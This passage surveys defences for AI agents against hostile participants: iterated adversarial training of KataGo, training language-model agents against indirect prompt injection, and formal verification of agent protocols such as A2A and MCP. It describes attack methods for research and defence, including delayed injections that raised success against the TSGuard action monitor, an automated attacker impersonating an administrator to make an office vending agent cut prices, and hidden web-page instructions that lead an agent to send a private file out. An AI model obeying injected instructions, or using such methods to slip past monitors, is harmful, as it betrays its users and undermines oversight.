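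In *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) measured how much overestimating an attacker weakens a defence. They trained two defenders on simulated networks of 50 machines, where an attacker tried to take over more than 80% of the machines with ransomware. The "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker who saw only the machines it controlled and their neighbours. The "pessimistic" defender trained against an attacker who saw everything the defender saw.

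In 500 test games against each kind of attacker, the pessimistic defender did worse on average than the optimistic one. It spent 42% of its actions on restoring machines, the action with the largest penalty, compared with 33% for the optimistic defender, and it overreacted to false alarms. This suggests that assuming the worst case is not always safer. However, the pessimistic defender had also trained badly. It had learned to keep its losses small instead of looking for a way to win, and longer training made it worse. Its worse results may therefore come partly from the difficulty of learning against a very strong opponent, rather than from caution itself.

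On the seller board, a buyer who acts on every offer from a single doubtful seller earns $0.2 - 0.7q$ per round on average, if an attacker in the slot always posts. A buyer who refuses all such offers earns nothing. If the seller is honest, refusing costs the buyer 0.2 per round, and the seller loses every sale.

Widespread suspicion can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose 20 of 100 sellers are attackers, so that $q = 0.2$ and buying is still worthwhile. If buyers overestimate the danger and stop buying, honest sellers have no reason to stay. Once 35 of them leave, attackers make up 20 of the remaining 65 sellers, or 31%, and refusing to buy becomes the right decision. Teams whose members suspect one another can lose the benefits of cooperation in a similar way.

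The buyer risks much less by trusting a doubtful seller when there is a second seller it knows to be honest. If the buyer buys only when both sellers post, it earns 0.28 per round when the doubtful seller is honest and 0.2 when that seller is an attacker who always posts. An attacker who never posts could block every purchase under this rule, but the buyer can then ignore the doubtful seller and follow the honest one alone, which earns 0.2 per round whatever the attacker knows or does.

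## Whether training against adversaries gives lasting robustness

A developer can train an agent against hostile participants before release, instead of guessing which participants are hostile once the agent is in use. Gleave and colleagues tried this with their robots, but new attackers beat the retrained robots too. Later researchers have repeated this cycle of attack and retraining many times, with stronger victims and far more computing power, to see whether attackers eventually stop finding weaknesses.

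### The training loop

*Iterated adversarial training* alternates between the two sides:

1. The developer freezes the victim's policy, $v_0$.
2. An attacker, $a_0$, trains against it until it wins reliably or the computing budget runs out.
3. The developer freezes the attacker and trains the victim against it, mixing in ordinary practice so that the victim keeps its other skills. The result is $v_1$.
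4. The developer freezes $v_1$, trains the attacker further to obtain $a_1$, and continues in the same way.

In *co-training*, both sides keep learning during the same run instead of taking long turns.

Go programs need this even though they already learn by playing against themselves, because that opponent has the same blind spots as the program. KataGo, the Go program that lost to the ring attack, evaluated its large ring-shaped groups of stones as safe when they weren't. In self-play, the opponent makes the same mistake and has little reason to attack the ring, so KataGo loses few games that would correct the error. The win rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because any program wins half its games against a copy of itself. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) identifies self-play as a likely cause of the weakness but doesn't prove it.

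Training only against the latest attacker can make a victim cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that always plays rock loses to paper, so it switches to scissors. The next attacker plays rock and the victim switches to paper, then the attacker plays scissors and the victim returns to rock. Each new victim beats the previous attacker, but none is harder to exploit than the first. To avoid losing on average to any of the three attackers, a victim has to learn to play each move with equal probability.

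*Population-based training* therefore keeps a pool of opponents. The pool cannot guarantee safety, because the worst attacker may be outside it. If $P$ is the pool, $v(\pi, \alpha)$ the victim's expected payoff against attacker $\alpha$, and $b(\pi)$ the best response to the victim in a zero-sum game, then

$$v(\pi, b(\pi)) \le \min_{\alpha \in P} v(\pi, \alpha).$$

The gap between the two sides depends on how varied the pool is. Attackers may need a varied pool of victims too. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find prompt injections. In early experiments with a single victim, the attacker often settled on a narrow range of attacks. When it trained against nine victims, its attacks on one did not always work on the others, which suggests that it had learned to look for each victim's particular weakness.

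### Three definitions of robustness

Tseng and colleagues tested defences on KataGo because Go should be an easy case to defend. KataGo is far better than any human, an attacker has few legal moves, and the game already requires playing well against an opponent who wants to win. They used three definitions of robustness.

A system is *human-robust* if it makes no serious mistakes that an ordinarily skilled person would avoid. The test for this uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the game and can have such a person take over the system's decisions at any moment. The system fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately do much better.

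*Training-compute robustness* is the computing power needed to train a successful attacker. For a policy $\pi$, it is

$$C_p(\pi) = \min\{\, c(\alpha) : \Pr(\alpha \text{ beats } \pi) \ge 1-p \,\},$$

where $c(\alpha)$ is the cost of training attacker $\alpha$, which may use no more computing power per move than the victim. Researchers can establish only an upper limit, since someone may find a cheaper method. For $p = 50\%$, the cost cannot exceed that of training the victim, because an equally good copy wins half the games. An attacker who steals the victim's network gets this copy without any training.

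*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly the victim's results against an attacker improve as the victim uses more compute at inference. For KataGo, this compute is measured in visits per move.

### Three defences and the attackers that beat them

KataGo's developer had already tried the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's practice games started from hand-built positions based on the ring attack. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found other versions of the attack.

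The defended network never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further, with 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variation on its old strategy.

An attacker trained from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack found a different one, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move. In February 2024 the developer added positions from this attack and a newer ring attack to KataGo's training. Another ring attacker beat the network released that May.

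For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran the training loop for nine rounds. The victim played 18% of its games against the latest frozen attacker and the rest against itself. Using 256 visits, the victim soon learned to beat each attacker more than 95% of the time, and it still beat the earlier ones. But the last attacker in the loop won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits.

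A stricter test used an attacker from outside the loop, which also started from the early version and trained with less than 5% of the victim's total computing power. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, again by capturing a ring.

That percentage understates how much compute the attack used relative to the defence. Training the victim took about 28,300 days on one graphics processor, but about 21,700 of those came before the defence began. The defence therefore added about 6,600 days, and the attacker's 1,401 days were about a fifth of that.

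The third defence changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring areas of the board. Its developer had suggested that this design might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never played this program, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a version trained further won 78% at 65,536 visits.

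The table shows the attackers' win rates at different search depths. Dashes mark combinations missing from Tseng and colleagues' summary of results.

| Defence | Attacker | Attacker's computing power, as a share of the victim's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
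| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Ring attack | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the loop | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from outside the loop | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 467% | – | – | 78% |

The last row is weak evidence of how much training an attack takes, because the transformer program was small and its attacker had trained mostly against KataGo.

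None of the defended programs was human-robust. Against the ring attacks, an amateur would capture the attacker's stones inside the ring before losing the ring. More thinking time protected the programs well against some attackers, including the gift attacker, but poorly against the strongest ones.

The nine rounds had produced many attackers, all of which captured rings. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside. A human would find these differences minor, but the victim had to learn each version separately.

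The defence also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version won 66% of its games against the version that had gone through nine rounds of adversarial training.

KataGo has changed since these tests. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that the program's new transformer network gives significantly stronger analysis. Kang (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Electronic Times*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a July 2026 match with a two-stone head start. Neither report shows how well KataGo now resists a trained attacker, because strength in normal play is a poor guide to that. Testing it would require training a new attacker against the new network, and no such test seems to have been published.

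### Attackers that write to language-model agents

In 2026, three research groups published systems that train language-model agents against indirect prompt injection. The systems differ mainly in how the attacker searches and how it is rewarded.

Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, trained a web agent inside a world model, here a language model that predicts the next web page after each action. Their attacker, also a language model, learns by trial and error. It writes one instruction and chooses the step at which to insert it into the page.

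To score an attack, the researchers take runs in which the agent succeeded without interference, replay them up to that step, insert the instruction and let the agent continue. The attacker's reward is the share of those runs that now fail, minus a penalty for repeating similar attacks. Hashmi and colleagues call each of these failures a "success flip". Because only successful runs are used, the attacker gets no reward for tasks the agent would have failed anyway.

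*CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker inject text several times during one task. The attacker sees the agent's visible actions and can revise its next message if the first one fails. It is first trained to imitate successful attacks written by stronger models, then improves through reinforcement learning. It receives a reward of 1 for a successful attack and 0.05 for a correctly formatted attack that fails. The agent receives 1 if it finishes the task safely, −0.2 if it stays safe but doesn't finish, and −1 if the attack succeeds, even if the agent also finishes the task.

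The attacker and the agent each train against current and past versions of the other. Saved attackers are then tested against two stronger models, and the agent learns to imitate the runs in which those models resisted the attack and completed the task.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, use a search program instead of a trained attacker. Its options form a tree, with branches for when to inject text, which method to use and what exactly to write. From a branch point $u$, the program follows the branch $v$ with the highest value of

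$$\frac{N_v^{\mathrm{succ}}}{N_v}\,\tilde\Lambda_v + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_u}{N_v}}.$$

$N_v$ and $N_u$ count the attempts so far, $N_v^{\mathrm{succ}}$ counts the successes, and $C$ sets how much the program explores. $\tilde\Lambda_v$ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how long the agent behaved normally before it began to serve the attacker. The first term favours attacks that succeed after a delay, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried.

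Delayed attacks are harder to recognise. Yang, Ou and colleagues rewrote 48 standard attacks so that the harmful action came after several plausible steps, without changing the attacker's goal. The success rate against TSGuard, a program that screens an agent's actions, rose from 8.3% to 54.2%. The rate against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 6.2% to 20.8%.

CoDeL scores the agent separately for safety and for useful work. The agent gains 2 points for refusing an injection and loses 8 for obeying one. It gains 1.2 points for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted step. It also loses up to half a point for badly formatted output.

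### Attacks from outside the training loop

The table compares results before and after training. The AdvSim2Real figures are the share of tasks the agent completed under attack, so higher is better. The CoER and CoDeL figures are the share of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

| System | Attacks from the researchers' main test | Attacks from outside sources | Tasks completed without an attack |
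|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim2Real | 48.1% → 57.5% completed | 23.0% → 30.7% completed | 74.9% → 81.3% |
| CoER | 41.3% → 0.2% succeeded | 37.4% → 14.1% succeeded | 77.9% → 80.5% |
| CoDeL | 36.4% → 4.2% succeeded | 8.1% and 12.4% succeeded after training | 63.2% → 77.9% |

The outside attacker for AdvSim2Real was Kimi-K3, a large model that had taken no part in the training. With just one injected notice per task, it still reduced the trained agent's completion rate from 81.3% to 30.7%. The injection may have made some of those tasks impossible, which Hashmi and colleagues didn't check. They also measured all attacks in the simulated web.

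Much of AdvSim2Real's improvement came from training without attackers. The agent first trained on tasks it could solve about half the time, which raised its task completion against the system's own attackers from 48.1% to 54.3%, about two-thirds of the total gain. Hashmi and colleagues did not test the agent from this stage against Kimi-K3, so it isn't clear how much the later training against attackers helped in that test.

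In CoER, practice against fixed attacks alone reduced attack success from 41.3% to 31.0%. Attack success was 28.1% against a separate agent that trained alongside a learning attacker, and adding a pool of past opponents lowered it only slightly, to 25.8%. Imitating stronger models then lowered it to 0.2%.

But co-training contributed to that last step. When an agent without co-training imitated the same demonstrations, 6.0% of attacks still succeeded.

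Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also froze the finished agent and kept training an attacker against it. The attacker's success rate never exceeded 0.59%. This is much better than the Go defences achieved, but the attacker came from the same training run and used the same base model as the agent. When four saved attackers had two attempts each at every task, at least one attempt succeeded in 5.0% of cases.

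The imitation stage helped a great deal in the main test, but on a separate benchmark, AgentLAB, it lowered the success rate of attacks by GPT-5.4 only from 15.8% to 14.1%. AgentLAB's tasks are also different, so the change of attacker may not be the only reason for the smaller effect. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models could expose weaknesses that theirs missed.

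The outside attacks on CoDeL came from two benchmarks, AutoDojo and ASPI, which both adapt their attacks to the defence being tested. CoDeL did better than the three alternatives tested. The best of these, Meta-SecAlign, let through 18.9% of attacks on AutoDojo and 17.5% on ASPI.

Changing the attacks during training seems to have helped. When Yang, Ou and colleagues trained the agent on a fixed set of attacks, it learned to resist nearly all of them within three rounds and had little left to learn. In the main test, 9.7% of attacks succeeded against this agent, compared with 4.2% against the agent trained with the full method.

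### The effect on useful work

All three systems completed more tasks after training, even without an attack. But their training also included practice on ordinary tasks or demonstrations by stronger models, so this doesn't show that learning to resist attacks doesn't itself hurt their performance.

In CoDeL's tests, the agent trained without the reward for progress completed 57.4% of tasks when nobody attacked, down from 63.2% before training. With that reward, it completed 77.9%.

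An average can also hide losses in one area. CoER's imitation stage lowered the agent's safe completion rate by 15 percentage points on a set of travel tasks with standard attacks, although attacks succeeded no more often than before.

### Training at OpenAI

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained the models it releases on attacks from automated attackers. It trained its latest attacker, GPT-Red, with about as much computing power as it recently used for the reinforcement-learning stage of a GPT-5 model. GPT-Red can change a single tool result or a few unprotected files, see how the victim responds, and revise its attack. The practice tasks include web browsing, email, programming and using a computer through screenshots, as OpenAI's Atlas browser agent does. In the screenshot tasks, the attacker might control an advertisement or a user comment.

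GPT-Red can also attack as an ordinary participant. An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked to customers over Slack. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

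Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red succeeded in fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest. In tests with attacks, datasets and a type of task that OpenAI had left out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. OpenAI also reports a sixfold reduction in failures on its hardest test of direct injections. According to The Hacker News (2026), the comparison is with GPT-5.5, released four months earlier. Wallace and colleagues still describe robustness as "far from solved".

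The 4% figure comes from an attacker that could experiment on GPT-5.6 but had trained only against earlier models, up to GPT-5.5. The Go victims also did well against attackers trained on their predecessors, then lost to attackers trained on the victims themselves. A comparable test would be to train GPT-Red further against the finished GPT-5.6. However, the contest scenarios left out the extra protections around a deployed model, so real attackers may succeed less often.

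### Higher costs or patched instances

Training can be worthwhile even if some attack always remains. Suppose an attack costs $C$ to develop, succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $G$ each time. If further attempts are free, the attacker needs

$$N = \frac{C}{pG}$$

attempts to break even. For an attack that costs $10,000 and earns $50, that is 500 attempts at a success rate of 40%, but 100,000 at 0.2%. A service might well notice and block the attacker before then. If one success is worth $1 million, however, five attempts are enough even at 0.2%. The same training could therefore stop petty fraud but not the theft of a company's secrets.

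The defender is worse off when attackers can share what they find. In Go, a human expert learned to carry out several of the attacks on the defended programs too.

A more pessimistic interpretation is that training stops particular attacks but leaves the underlying weakness in place. The Go results support this, since new ring attacks beat all three defences. The 48 rewritten injections also support it, since they defeated other defences far more often than the originals did, with the same goals.

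But the Go results also show that the defence increased the compute needed to attack a victim that searches more before each move. The original ring attacker trained for 2,223 processor-days and won 97% of games against the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. After nine rounds of defence, the best attacker won 59% at 4,096 visits, and its training had taken 7,337 processor-days in total. The defended victim still took relatively little compute to attack at 512 visits, where 1,401 processor-days of training were enough for an 81% win rate.

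On this evidence, adversarial training is worth doing, but a low success rate against the attackers used in training is weak evidence of how long the protection will last. It would help to measure, after every round, how much effort a new attacker needs to reach the same success rate. If that effort keeps rising, training is making attacks harder in general. If it levels off while new versions of old attacks keep appearing, training is mostly fixing individual attacks. The new attackers should include some that start from scratch and use a different model, because attackers from the training loop tend to repeat what already worked.

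Researchers could also leave a whole class of attack out of training. For example, they could train an agent only against hidden instructions, then test it against a seller who lies about a product or a negotiator who invents a deadline. If it resisted these as well, it would have learned something more general than how to recognise an injection. All the language-model results above concern injected or overriding instructions, so they don't show whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack.

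The defender also needs a lot of computing power to find enough attacks. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the victim to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less computing power. They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is trying to learn how to beat it, so that the attacker no longer has a fixed target.

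## What can be verified against every action of another agent

An agent that beats every attacker its developers train may still lose to one they never thought of. Ruling out all attackers requires a proof that covers every strategy open to them. Researchers who study cryptographic protocols have worked on such proofs since the 1980s, and their standard attacker is also a participant.

### The Dolev–Yao attacker

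A cryptographic protocol is a fixed exchange of messages, such as the one a browser uses to set up a secure connection with a bank. In Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao's 1983 model, the attacker controls the network, so it can intercept, block, replay, reorder and inject messages. It can also take part under its own name and with its own keys. These abilities make it both a co-present attacker and an input attacker. *Graded Symbolic Verification with a Fuzzy Dolev-Yao Attacker Model* (2026) reports that this attacker is usually programmed as an active participant that builds new messages from what it has learned. Its only limit is that it cannot break the cryptography, so without the right key it can pass on an encrypted message but not read it.

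An attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol shows why it matters that the attacker can take part. The 1978 protocol lets two parties, Alice and Bob, confirm each other's identity. Here $\{\ldots\}_B$ is a message that only Bob can read, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are random numbers that Alice and Bob, respectively, create for each run.

1. Alice sends Bob $\{N_A, \text{Alice}\}_B$.
2. Bob sends Alice $\{N_A, N_B\}_A$.
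3. Alice sends Bob $\{N_B\}_B$.

Each party returns a number that only the intended reader could have decrypted. In 1995, Gavin Lowe found that a dishonest participant, Mallory, can still impersonate Alice. Alice first opens an ordinary session with Mallory. Mallory decrypts her message, encrypts it again for Bob and sends it on. Bob replies with $\{N_A, N_B\}_A$, which is both numbers encrypted for Alice. Mallory cannot read this but forwards it to Alice, who takes it for Mallory's reply and sends back $N_B$, encrypted for Mallory. Mallory passes $N_B$ to Bob, who now believes he is talking to Alice. Lowe's repair adds Bob's name to the second message, so that Alice notices the reply isn't from Mallory.

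The attack doesn't break any cipher, and it went unpublished for 17 years after the protocol appeared. Researchers have since used the Dolev–Yao model widely to check protocols by computer. *AutoTam* (2026) explains that a proof of secrecy has to show that the attacker never learns the secret, whatever order the participants act in and whatever messages the attacker changes or invents. The analyst doesn't have to list the attackers. Cervesato proved that the Dolev–Yao attacker can reproduce any attack possible in the symbolic model, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026).

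It is not always possible to obtain these proofs. *Formalization of security* (2026) notes that a computer can decide security in polynomial time in Dolev and Yao's original model. But once participants can create fresh random values, as Alice and Bob do, the problem is *undecidable* in general, which means no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, however long it runs. Verification programs therefore rely on heuristics or check only a limited number of steps.

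### Agent protocols under attack by a participant

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI agent to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations find one another and delegate tasks. *Systematization of Knowledge* (December 2025) described formal verification of MCP as largely open. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April 2026) found that agents still had no formal security model comparable to Dolev and Yao's. Two studies have since begun to address this gap.

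*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the A2A protocol assuming an attacker who uses only its own operations. The attacker has logged in properly, follows every requirement and recommendation, and has turned on every optional safeguard. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn 929 statements from the specification into a state machine with 37 states and 76 transitions, then looked for permitted sequences of steps that violate the protocol's security goals.

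Researchers found 11 vulnerabilities. For example, A2A groups related messages into a conversation but doesn't record who owns it, so another client can add a task to the victim's conversation, read its contents and influence what happens next. Agents also describe their own skills, and the protocol doesn't check these descriptions. A hostile agent can claim a skill it lacks, receive confidential data with the task, and return invented results without causing an error.

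Expert review confirmed 73.3% of the vulnerabilities the method reported. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the formal model, it proposed nine attacks, all of which broke the protocol's rules. The formal model helped, but people still had to check the output. The method also does not show that it has found every attack.

In *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked five protocols, including MCP and A2A, with a program that explores every sequence of steps up to a set length. They extended the Dolev–Yao attacker so that it can also plant instructions in web pages, tool outputs and messages, exaggerate its own abilities, and gain authority when agents delegate tasks to one another.

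Of 55 combinations of a protocol and a security check, 35 failed, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or were not checked. Many failures are gaps in a specification rather than violations of it. For example, A2A sets no limit on delegation, so an agent can pass on more authority than it received.

When Zheng and colleagues then combined protocols in pairs, 30 of 43 security requirements failed. In the case that motivated their study, an agent uses one MCP server to fetch a web page that contains a hidden instruction. It then reads a private file through a second server and sends the file to the attacker through the first. Both servers work correctly, and neither the protocol text nor either server is responsible for preventing this sequence.

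The other 13 requirements held, but the checks covered only small models. A typical model had three agents, six or eight messages and a limit of 12 operations. Zheng and colleagues argue that larger models aren't needed to reveal the attacks they report. That argument supports the 30 failures, but it doesn't show that these 13 requirements would hold in larger models, because an attack might need a fourth agent or a thirteenth operation.

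### Solving a small game exactly

These protocol checks ask whether an attack is possible at all. For an agent that acts under uncertainty, it is often more useful to know how likely the harm is. *Model checking* of stochastic games can calculate this. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, extended a program called PRISM-games to games in which players choose their actions at the same time. A user can state a requirement such as "whatever the other agent does, the chance of reaching an unsafe state is at most 1%":

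$$\langle\langle v \rangle\rangle \; P_{\le 0.01}\,[\, F \; \text{unsafe} \,].$$

The double brackets mean that the victim $v$ has a strategy that meets the requirement against every strategy of the other players. $F$ stands for "at some point in the future", and $F^{\le 3}$ for "within three steps".

Suppose a company's payment agent has time each day to verify only one type of request, invoices or changes of bank details. Each day a fraudster submits a false request of one of these types. The game has four states. The fraudster starts as an *outsider*, may become an approved *supplier*, and ends up *paid*, which is the unsafe state, or *banned*. If the agent verifies the type the fraudster chose, it bans the fraudster for good. Otherwise an outsider becomes a supplier with probability 0.2, and a supplier gets paid with probability 0.1. If neither happens, the state stays the same.

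Let $V_k(s)$ be the chance of a fraudulent payment within $k$ days, starting from state $s$, when both sides play as well as possible. With no days left, it is 1 in the paid state and 0 in the others. *Backward induction* starts there and adds one day at a time. If the agent verifies the wrong type, the chance of a payment is

$$m_k(\text{supplier}) = 0.1 + 0.9\,V_{k-1}(\text{supplier}),$$

$$m_k(\text{outsider}) = 0.2\,V_{k-1}(\text{supplier}) + 0.8\,V_{k-1}(\text{outsider}).$$

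If the agent verifies the right type, the chance is zero. Each day is therefore a small game of its own:

| | Fraudster sends an invoice | Fraudster changes bank details |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent verifies invoices** | 0 | $m_k$ |
| **Agent verifies bank details** | $m_k$ | 0 |

The agent does best by choosing each type half the time, which gives $V_k = m_k/2$.

| Days left | Chance of payment, starting as a supplier | Chance of payment, starting as an outsider |
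|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00% | 0% |
| 2 | 7.25% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 8.26% | 0.93% |
| 4 | 8.72% | 1.20% |

If the fraudster starts as an outsider, the agent can meet the 1% requirement for three days but not for four. With no time limit, the chance settles at about 1.5%. These figures hold for every strategy the fraudster could use, including those that depend on everything that has happened so far.

An agent that verifies invoices every day does much worse. A fraudster who always changes bank details has a 5.4% chance of getting paid within three days and is certain to get paid eventually.

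Kwiatkowska and colleagues' method also solves a small game like this for every state at every step. The result is exact for a fixed number of steps and approximate when there is no limit. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) explains that PRISM-games first builds the entire game, which restricts it to fairly small problems. A system described by 30 yes-or-no facts can have more than a billion states.

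### What the players cannot see

In the payment game, both sides know the current state, whereas a real payment agent wouldn't know which supplier is a fraudster. This makes no difference here, because an even mix is the best choice in both states. But in most games, hidden information changes the best strategy, and it can make the question undecidable.

Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can always decide whether a player who sees only part of the state can reach a given state with more than a given probability. Their result applies to a single player in an environment with chance events and no time limit. The player could be an attacker with a limited view of a frozen victim, and the given state could be the unsafe one.

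Verification can be undecidable for teams even without chance events. *Alternating-time temporal logic* is a language for stating what a group of agents can bring about whatever the others do. Dima and Țiplea proved in 2011 that checking such statements is undecidable when the members of a group see different things and remember everything they have seen. For a single defender without chance events, checking is decidable but can take exponential time.

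Several restrictions make the questions decidable again. The last two in the table are for games without chance events.

| Restriction | Why it helps | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of steps | There are finitely many plans to compare | Attacks that take longer |
| A fixed amount of memory for each player | Strategies have a limited size | Players who remember more |
| Ordered information, where each team member sees everything the next one sees | Better-informed members know what the others know | Teams whose members each hold private information |
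| Public actions | Everyone can follow how the others' knowledge changes | Secret moves |

An analyst who only needs an upper limit on the harm can assume that the attacker sees everything, which removes part of the difficulty. A victim that is safe against this attacker is also safe against one with a limited view. If the victim is frozen and has finite memory, the attacker's problem is then an ordinary MDP, which can be solved in polynomial time. McMahan and colleagues point out that their method for finding optimal attacks can therefore also certify a fixed policy. The analyst can't make the same assumption about the victim, because overstating what the victim sees would make it look safer than it is.

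For a language-model agent, the state has to include the prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts of 1,000 fragments. That is too many for an exact calculation, even where the question is decidable.

### Proofs, trained attackers and runtime checks

Tests and proofs limit the worst case from opposite sides. If $h(\alpha)$ is the chance that attacker $\alpha$ harms a frozen victim, then

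$$\max_{\alpha\ \text{tested}} h(\alpha) \;\le\; \max_{\text{all}\ \alpha} h(\alpha) \;\le\; \text{proved limit}.$$

Testing an agent against an attacker who hasn't been trained to exploit it can understate the risk. Suppose a tester runs the payment agent that always verifies invoices against a fraudster who picks a type of request at random. This fraudster succeeds within three days only 0.93% of the time, so the agent seems to meet the 1% requirement. But a fraudster who has learned the agent's habit succeeds 5.4% of the time, so the agent doesn't meet it.

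More trials with the same attacker would not reveal the difference. After 299 trials without a success, a tester can be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds less than 1% of the time, but has learned nothing about other attackers.

A runtime check, such as a filter on tool calls, can guarantee that an agent follows a rule like "pay only approved accounts", even if nobody can predict how the agent or the attacker will behave. But following the rule doesn't ensure a good outcome, since an approved supplier may deliver worthless goods.

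| Kind of assurance | What it establishes | Size of system handled | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof over all strategies in a model | An upper limit on harm, or that no violation is possible | Small protocol models and the permission software around an agent | Whether the model matches the real system |
| Trained attacker | A lower limit on the worst harm | Complete systems, such as KataGo and GPT-5.6 | Attackers that nobody has trained |
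| Runtime check | Every action that passes through the check obeys the rule | Agents of any size, because the check treats the model as a black box | Harm through permitted actions, and actions that bypass the check |

A proof can also cover the runtime check. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) gives such a proof for agents that buy or create resources such as cloud servers. A permitted purchase may come with a password that lets the agent do far more than its owner intended. The proposed system therefore quarantines each new resource, inspects what the provider delivered, and releases it only if everything the agent holds stays within its limits.

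The proof covers every sequence of steps the system accepts, including crashes and repeated requests. An agent can't evade a limit by splitting an order into smaller ones, because the system rejects the first one that would exceed it. A refund doesn't free any of the limit, because the agent may still have access to the resource.

In tests, the system completed all 20 legitimate sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The proof rests on 11 assumptions, and the paper states that it doesn't show whether a particular provider or installation satisfies them. If an agent can use a resource without going through the system, the guarantee does not cover that use.

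*PCM* (2026) applies a similar approach to claims agents make to one another, such as a claim to have finished a task. It treats a claim as proven only if records written by someone other than the agent support it. In a test with false claims, it classed all 72 claims that rested only on the agent's own report as unproven. Models of deployed protocols accepted between 70.8% and 100% of the same false claims. An agent that has been misled by an injected instruction can still ask for anything its permissions allow.

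None of these proofs covers the language model. They assume its output could be hostile and limit what can happen as a result. Researchers can test a model itself by training an attacker against it. They found KataGo's weakness this way, although Go is far too large to solve exactly.

Many security designs are neither proved secure nor tested against a trained attacker. *SAGA* (2025) describes a system that controls which agents may contact one another, argues informally that it is secure, and tests it against eight kinds of hostile agent. The system stopped seven. The eighth had a valid access token, so the system let it communicate until the token expired or reached its quota. These tests confirm that the design works as intended against attacks its designers had thought of.

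Runtime checks have their own assumptions and limits. AgentArmor traces where each request came from, but Wang and colleagues assume that tools report their results accurately and that nobody has tampered with the model. Mellafe Zuvic notes that ScopeGate, which checks the values in tool calls, doesn't limit what the agent writes to its user. An agent that can't send money to a fraudster might still persuade its user to do so.

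### Actions missing from the model

The main objection to verification is that a proof covers only the actions in the model, while a real attacker will look for others. Suppose the payment agent also accepts refund requests without verifying them, and the analyst left them out of the model. If false refund requests work as well as the other two types, a fraudster who sends only those has a 5.4% chance of being paid within three days. The proof of 0.93% is correct only for a company that doesn't accept refund requests.

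The same problem affects the larger studies. The Dolev–Yao attacker cannot exploit a weakness in the cipher. Lotfi and colleagues look only for flaws in the A2A specification, so they would miss a programming error in a particular product. Yang and colleagues make the related point that monitors can support claims only about the interactions they observe.

A model at least lists actions, and the developer can compare this list with the real system and then enforce it. In the payment example, the company could add refund requests to the types the agent chooses from at random each day to verify. With three types, the chance of a fraudulent payment within three days would be 1.9%, still above the limit. If the company instead stopped accepting refund requests, the chance would return to 0.93%, and the original proof would apply. Removing an action can therefore be safer than learning to defend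 against it, although honest customers would lose their refunds.

The system in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* enforces its list automatically by rejecting any resource type, provider setup or data field it doesn't recognise. The developer must still check that no other route exists, and check again whenever the software changes. Zheng and colleagues link each part of their models to the sentence in the specification it came from, partly because agent protocols change so quickly that a single audit soon goes out of date.

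An attacker's abilities are easier to audit when the attacker is another agent in the environment than when it can alter any observation within a numerical limit. A developer can inspect which operations a marketplace offers its sellers, and can remove one, but nobody can inspect a real system to find out whether its attackers will change pixel values by at most 8.

Messages are harder to list, because "send a message" is a single operation that can carry any text. An analyst can instead assume, as engineers who favour confinement do, that a message may cause the agent that receives it to propose any action, and then list that agent's tools and permissions. With the right checks in place, a developer might prove that no message can make the agent pay anyone except three approved suppliers, or spend more than $500 a day. The developer would still need to test whether the agent chooses the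 right supplier.
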